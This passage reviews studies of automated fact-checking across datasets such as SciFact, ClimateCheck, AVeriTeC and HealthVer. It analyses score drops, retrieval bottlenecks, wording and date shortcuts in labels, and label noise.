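SANCTUARY was built for AVeriTeC, so SciFact and ClimateCheck were both new to it. It scored 0.70 on SciFact, the best of any system tested and higher than its own score on AVeriTeC, but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which is worse than random labels. The drop between SciFact and ClimateCheck therefore doesn't show what happens when a system moves from familiar to unfamiliar data.

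The 0.31 is also doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by label gives SANCTUARY F1 scores of 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37 on ClimateCheck, which average 0.51. That average would be well above guessing. It would still be a large fall from 0.70, but only about half as large as the fall to 0.31.

Of the two competition systems, SANCTUARY was right about more AVeriTeC claims (71%, compared with 61%), but AIC CTU had the higher official score, which also requires good evidence. On the other three datasets, SANCTUARY had the higher official score.

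### Finding evidence and using it

Usmanova and colleagues ran Llama with and without search results, using the same prompt, and then replaced the search results with gold evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change | Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no evidence to search results | Llama 8B | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
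| From no evidence to search results | Llama 70B | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
| From search results to gold evidence | Llama 8B | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| From search results to gold evidence | Llama 70B | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Gold evidence raised scores by 14 to 22 points in every case, and the researchers conclude that search is the main bottleneck. AIC CTU's search results are consistent with this. Its top five results contained 73% of the relevant abstracts for SciFact claims but only 10% for ClimateCheck claims, for which it had about 76 times as many abstracts to search.

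But on ClimateCheck, gold evidence didn't make up for the accuracy lost when models were given search results. Adding the two changes puts Llama 70B about 4 points below its accuracy with no evidence, and Llama 8B about 10 points below. These figures are approximate because the two comparisons used slightly different search methods. Still, if a model does worse with the right abstracts than with no evidence, better search won't solve the whole problem.

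The ClimateCheck figures have the same flaw as SANCTUARY's score. In the per-label breakdown, search results still lower Llama 8B's macro F1, from 0.47 to 0.33, but they raise Llama 70B's from 0.45 to 0.50. Search results may therefore not harm the larger model.

The researchers repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger closed model, on small samples. They also let it ask for a second round of searching when it was unsure:

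| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct out of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81%) | 38 (69%) |
| Search results | 24 (38%) | 33 (60%) |
| Search results, with a second round if needed | 30 (48%) | 31 (56%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87%) | 39 (71%) |

On AVeriTeC, search results helped Llama but more than halved Claude's accuracy. The paper doesn't break down Claude's errors, but a likely reason for the drop is that Claude followed its instructions and answered "not enough evidence" when the search found nothing useful. That answer counts as an error if the recorded label is "refuted". Claude also had less to gain from searching, since it judged 51 of the claims correctly without any evidence. Its training data may have included the facts or the published fact-checks.

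On ClimateCheck, the number of claims classified correctly differs by only one between gold evidence and no evidence, and search results lead to only five fewer correct classifications. These samples are too small to show whether evidence matters on this dataset.

### Informal claims and scientific abstracts

ClimateCheck is hard to search partly because its claims and evidence use different words. Usmanova and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If a claim with 15 distinct words and an abstract with 150 shared eight of them, the pair would score 8/157, or about 0.05.

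| Dataset | Average word overlap between claim and gold evidence |
|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 0.122 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.093 |
| SciFact | 0.087 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.047 |

Measured overlap falls as the evidence gets longer, which favors Climate-FEVER because its evidence is single sentences. SciFact and ClimateCheck are easier to compare because both use scientific abstracts, and SciFact's overlap is nearly twice as high. SciFact's claims come from scientific papers, while ClimateCheck's imitate tweets. In one of the paper's paraphrased examples, a post joked that the ice caps were "disappearing fast", and the search returned an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature.

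Climate-FEVER has the highest word overlap, but no system scored above 0.39 on it, so overlap doesn't fully predict scores. Its difficulty seems to come from the labels and from claims that need several passages.

### When the claim alone predicts the label

Logistic regression on the claim's words scored higher than random labels by 6.5 points of macro F1 on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on Climate-FEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck. Because of the large gain on ClimateCheck, Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the wording of its claims reveals their labels.

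Claude had no training on ClimateCheck, yet its macro F1 from the claims alone was 0.60, about the same as Longformer's. One explanation other than shortcuts is that a model with some knowledge of climate science can often tell which claims are true.

The other explanation is that claims are repeated within the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues list 3,199 claims for ClimateCheck, but even its expanded 2026 version has only 958 different ones, so the larger number must count claim-abstract pairs. If pairs with the same claim ended up in both the training and test data, Longformer could have repeated labels from its training data. Usmanova and colleagues don't say whether the split prevented this.

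Thibault and colleagues looked for shortcuts in a larger collection of 36 claim datasets, wherever the text, labels and dates allowed. They first gave a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out very common words such as "the". These words predicted the label far too well in six datasets: CoAID, IFND, MM-COVID, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15 and Twitter16. In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, though the labels vary more for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets containing "pfizer" are always labelled false and those containing "marijuana" always true. A model trained on this data could learn to label any statement about a politician false.

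Many of FEVER's labels can be guessed from the wording of its claims. It still passed this test because phrases that reveal the label, such as "did not", consist mostly of common words, which such tests leave out. Passing therefore rules out only the simplest shortcuts.

Their second test used the date-only classifier that they also ran on X-Fact. Dates predicted the labels too well in several other datasets, including MediaEval and Rumors. The problem was extreme in Twitter15 and Twitter16, where the date alone gave a macro F1 above 0.80, while GPT-4 with web search scored 0.58 and 0.49. This happens when researchers collect true and false claims in different periods. Since most datasets lack dates, the problem may be more common than the test could show.

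A model that relies on such a pattern will lose its advantage on new data, even from the same source and on the same topic. The news classifiers that had memorised websites failed on new sites for the same reason.

### A matched test with two biomedical datasets

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, controlled more variables than the other studies did. Kumar used two biomedical datasets, SciFact and HealthVer, and trained each model on 1,008 examples from one or the other. HealthVer pairs claims based on people's health queries with passages from medical research.

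The two datasets treat NEI differently. SciFact's NEI claims have no marked sentences, so their evidence field is empty, while every other claim has some evidence. In HealthVer, NEI claims come with relevant but inconclusive evidence. These are the F1 scores for Mistral-7B, an open language model:

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro F1 | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | SciFact | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
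| HealthVer | SciFact | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| HealthVer | HealthVer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SciFact | HealthVer | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The model trained on SciFact identified every "not enough information" (NEI) claim in SciFact but did very badly on those in HealthVer. It had learned to label a claim NEI when the evidence field was empty, but HealthVer's NEI claims have text in that field.

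Kumar argues that models collapsed in only one direction, from SciFact to HealthVer, and that this rules out a difference in domain as the cause. But Kumar compares each model's score on the other dataset with its score on the one it was trained on, and HealthVer is harder for every model. GPT-4o, with no training on either dataset, scored 0.86 on SciFact and 0.53 on HealthVer. Comparing two models on the same test is fairer. The model trained on the other dataset scored lower than the one trained on the dataset being tested, by 21 points on HealthVer and 19 points on SciFact.

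The loss was about the same in both directions. The shortcut explains most of the loss on HealthVer's NEI claims. But the model trained on HealthVer also lost 23 points on SciFact's refuted claims, which all have evidence, so the two datasets must differ in some other way too.

In one of Kumar's examples, GPT-4o was given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" with no evidence and answered "refuted". This is medically correct, since statins lower cholesterol, but it counted as wrong because SciFact's label is NEI (not enough information). Models trained on SciFact learn to label claims by the evidence supplied. Without that training, it is unclear whether a model should label the claim by that evidence or by medical fact.

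### Other transfer tests from 2026

Results don't always carry over even between datasets whose claims come from fact-checkers, such as LIAR and AVeriTeC. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested 11 small open models on LIAR, AVeriTeC and FACTors, a collection from 39 fact-checking organisations. They ran each claim through a model twice, once followed by the answer "true" and once by "false". The average difference in the model's internal values between the two runs gave a direction associated with falsehood. A small classifier then judged new claims by their position along that direction, without seeing any evidence.

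Accuracy typically fell by 5–10% when a direction taken from LIAR was tested on claims from FACTors, or the reverse, and by up to 20% when a direction taken from AVeriTeC was tested on FACTors. Barcelos and colleagues suggest that AVeriTeC transfers badly because its labels depend on evidence that a claim-only method doesn't use. Each test had only 100 claims, so the smaller falls amount to a handful of claims. If all 11 models judged the same 100 claims, their results are also weaker evidence than 11 tests on separate claims would be.

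Systems trained on FEVER seem to work better on other domains than they did in 2023. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that REAL, a system trained on FEVER, was 89% accurate on SciFact and 75% on Climate-FEVER. Pan's FEVER model had macro F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.49 on those datasets, but the two metrics aren't directly comparable.

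The same paper tests whether REAL's verdicts depend on evidence by removing that evidence in successive rounds. Accuracy collapsed immediately on FEVER and approached zero after about two rounds on the other datasets. A system that judged claims by their wording would have kept much of its accuracy, so REAL's results on new datasets are unlikely to come from that shortcut.

### What a fall in score can show

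A lower score on a second dataset shows that the system can't be relied on there, which is enough for someone deciding whether to use it. It doesn't show that the source of the claims caused the fall. SciFact and ClimateCheck, for example, differ in at least six ways:

| | SciFact | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Source of claims | Experts working from citations | Rephrased or generated claims in the style of tweets |
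| Topic | Life sciences | Climate |
| Abstracts to search | 5,183 | 394,269 |
| Relevant abstracts in SANCTUARY's top five | 65% | 12% |
| Word overlap with evidence | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Share of refuted examples | About a quarter | About an eighth |

The size of the collection alone could account for much of SANCTUARY's fall. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the kinds of reasoning also vary between datasets, even when every claim comes with a document.

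Some datasets are also harder than others. Thibault and colleagues tested GPT-4 on claims from many datasets without training it on them or letting it search. Its F1 was 0.89 on FEVER, 0.65 on Climate-FEVER, 0.64 on LIAR-New, 0.53 on X-Fact and 0.51 on LIAR. A system built on FEVER will therefore probably score lower on LIAR, even if it loses none of its ability.

Doubtful labels also limit what the scores can show. Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 errors and had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether the system or the recorded label was at fault. The two agreed at a kappa of only 0.55. Both considered 38% of the supposed errors to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The sample contains only errors, so it doesn't show what share of all labels are wrong, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. The researchers advise against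 interpreting gaps of less than about five points. That seems reasonable, but the larger falls still need explaining.

Comparing claims on a single topic would help, but the existing datasets make this difficult. Usmanova and colleagues looked for climate claims in their AVeriTeC test data and found six. SANCTUARY got five of them right, compared with 71% of AVeriTeC's claims overall, but six claims are far too few to show whether climate is a hard topic. A proper test would take equal numbers of climate claims from politicians, tweets and scientific papers, and have the same annotators label them using the same rules and collection of evidence. If scores still differed, the source of the claims would be a much more likely cause.
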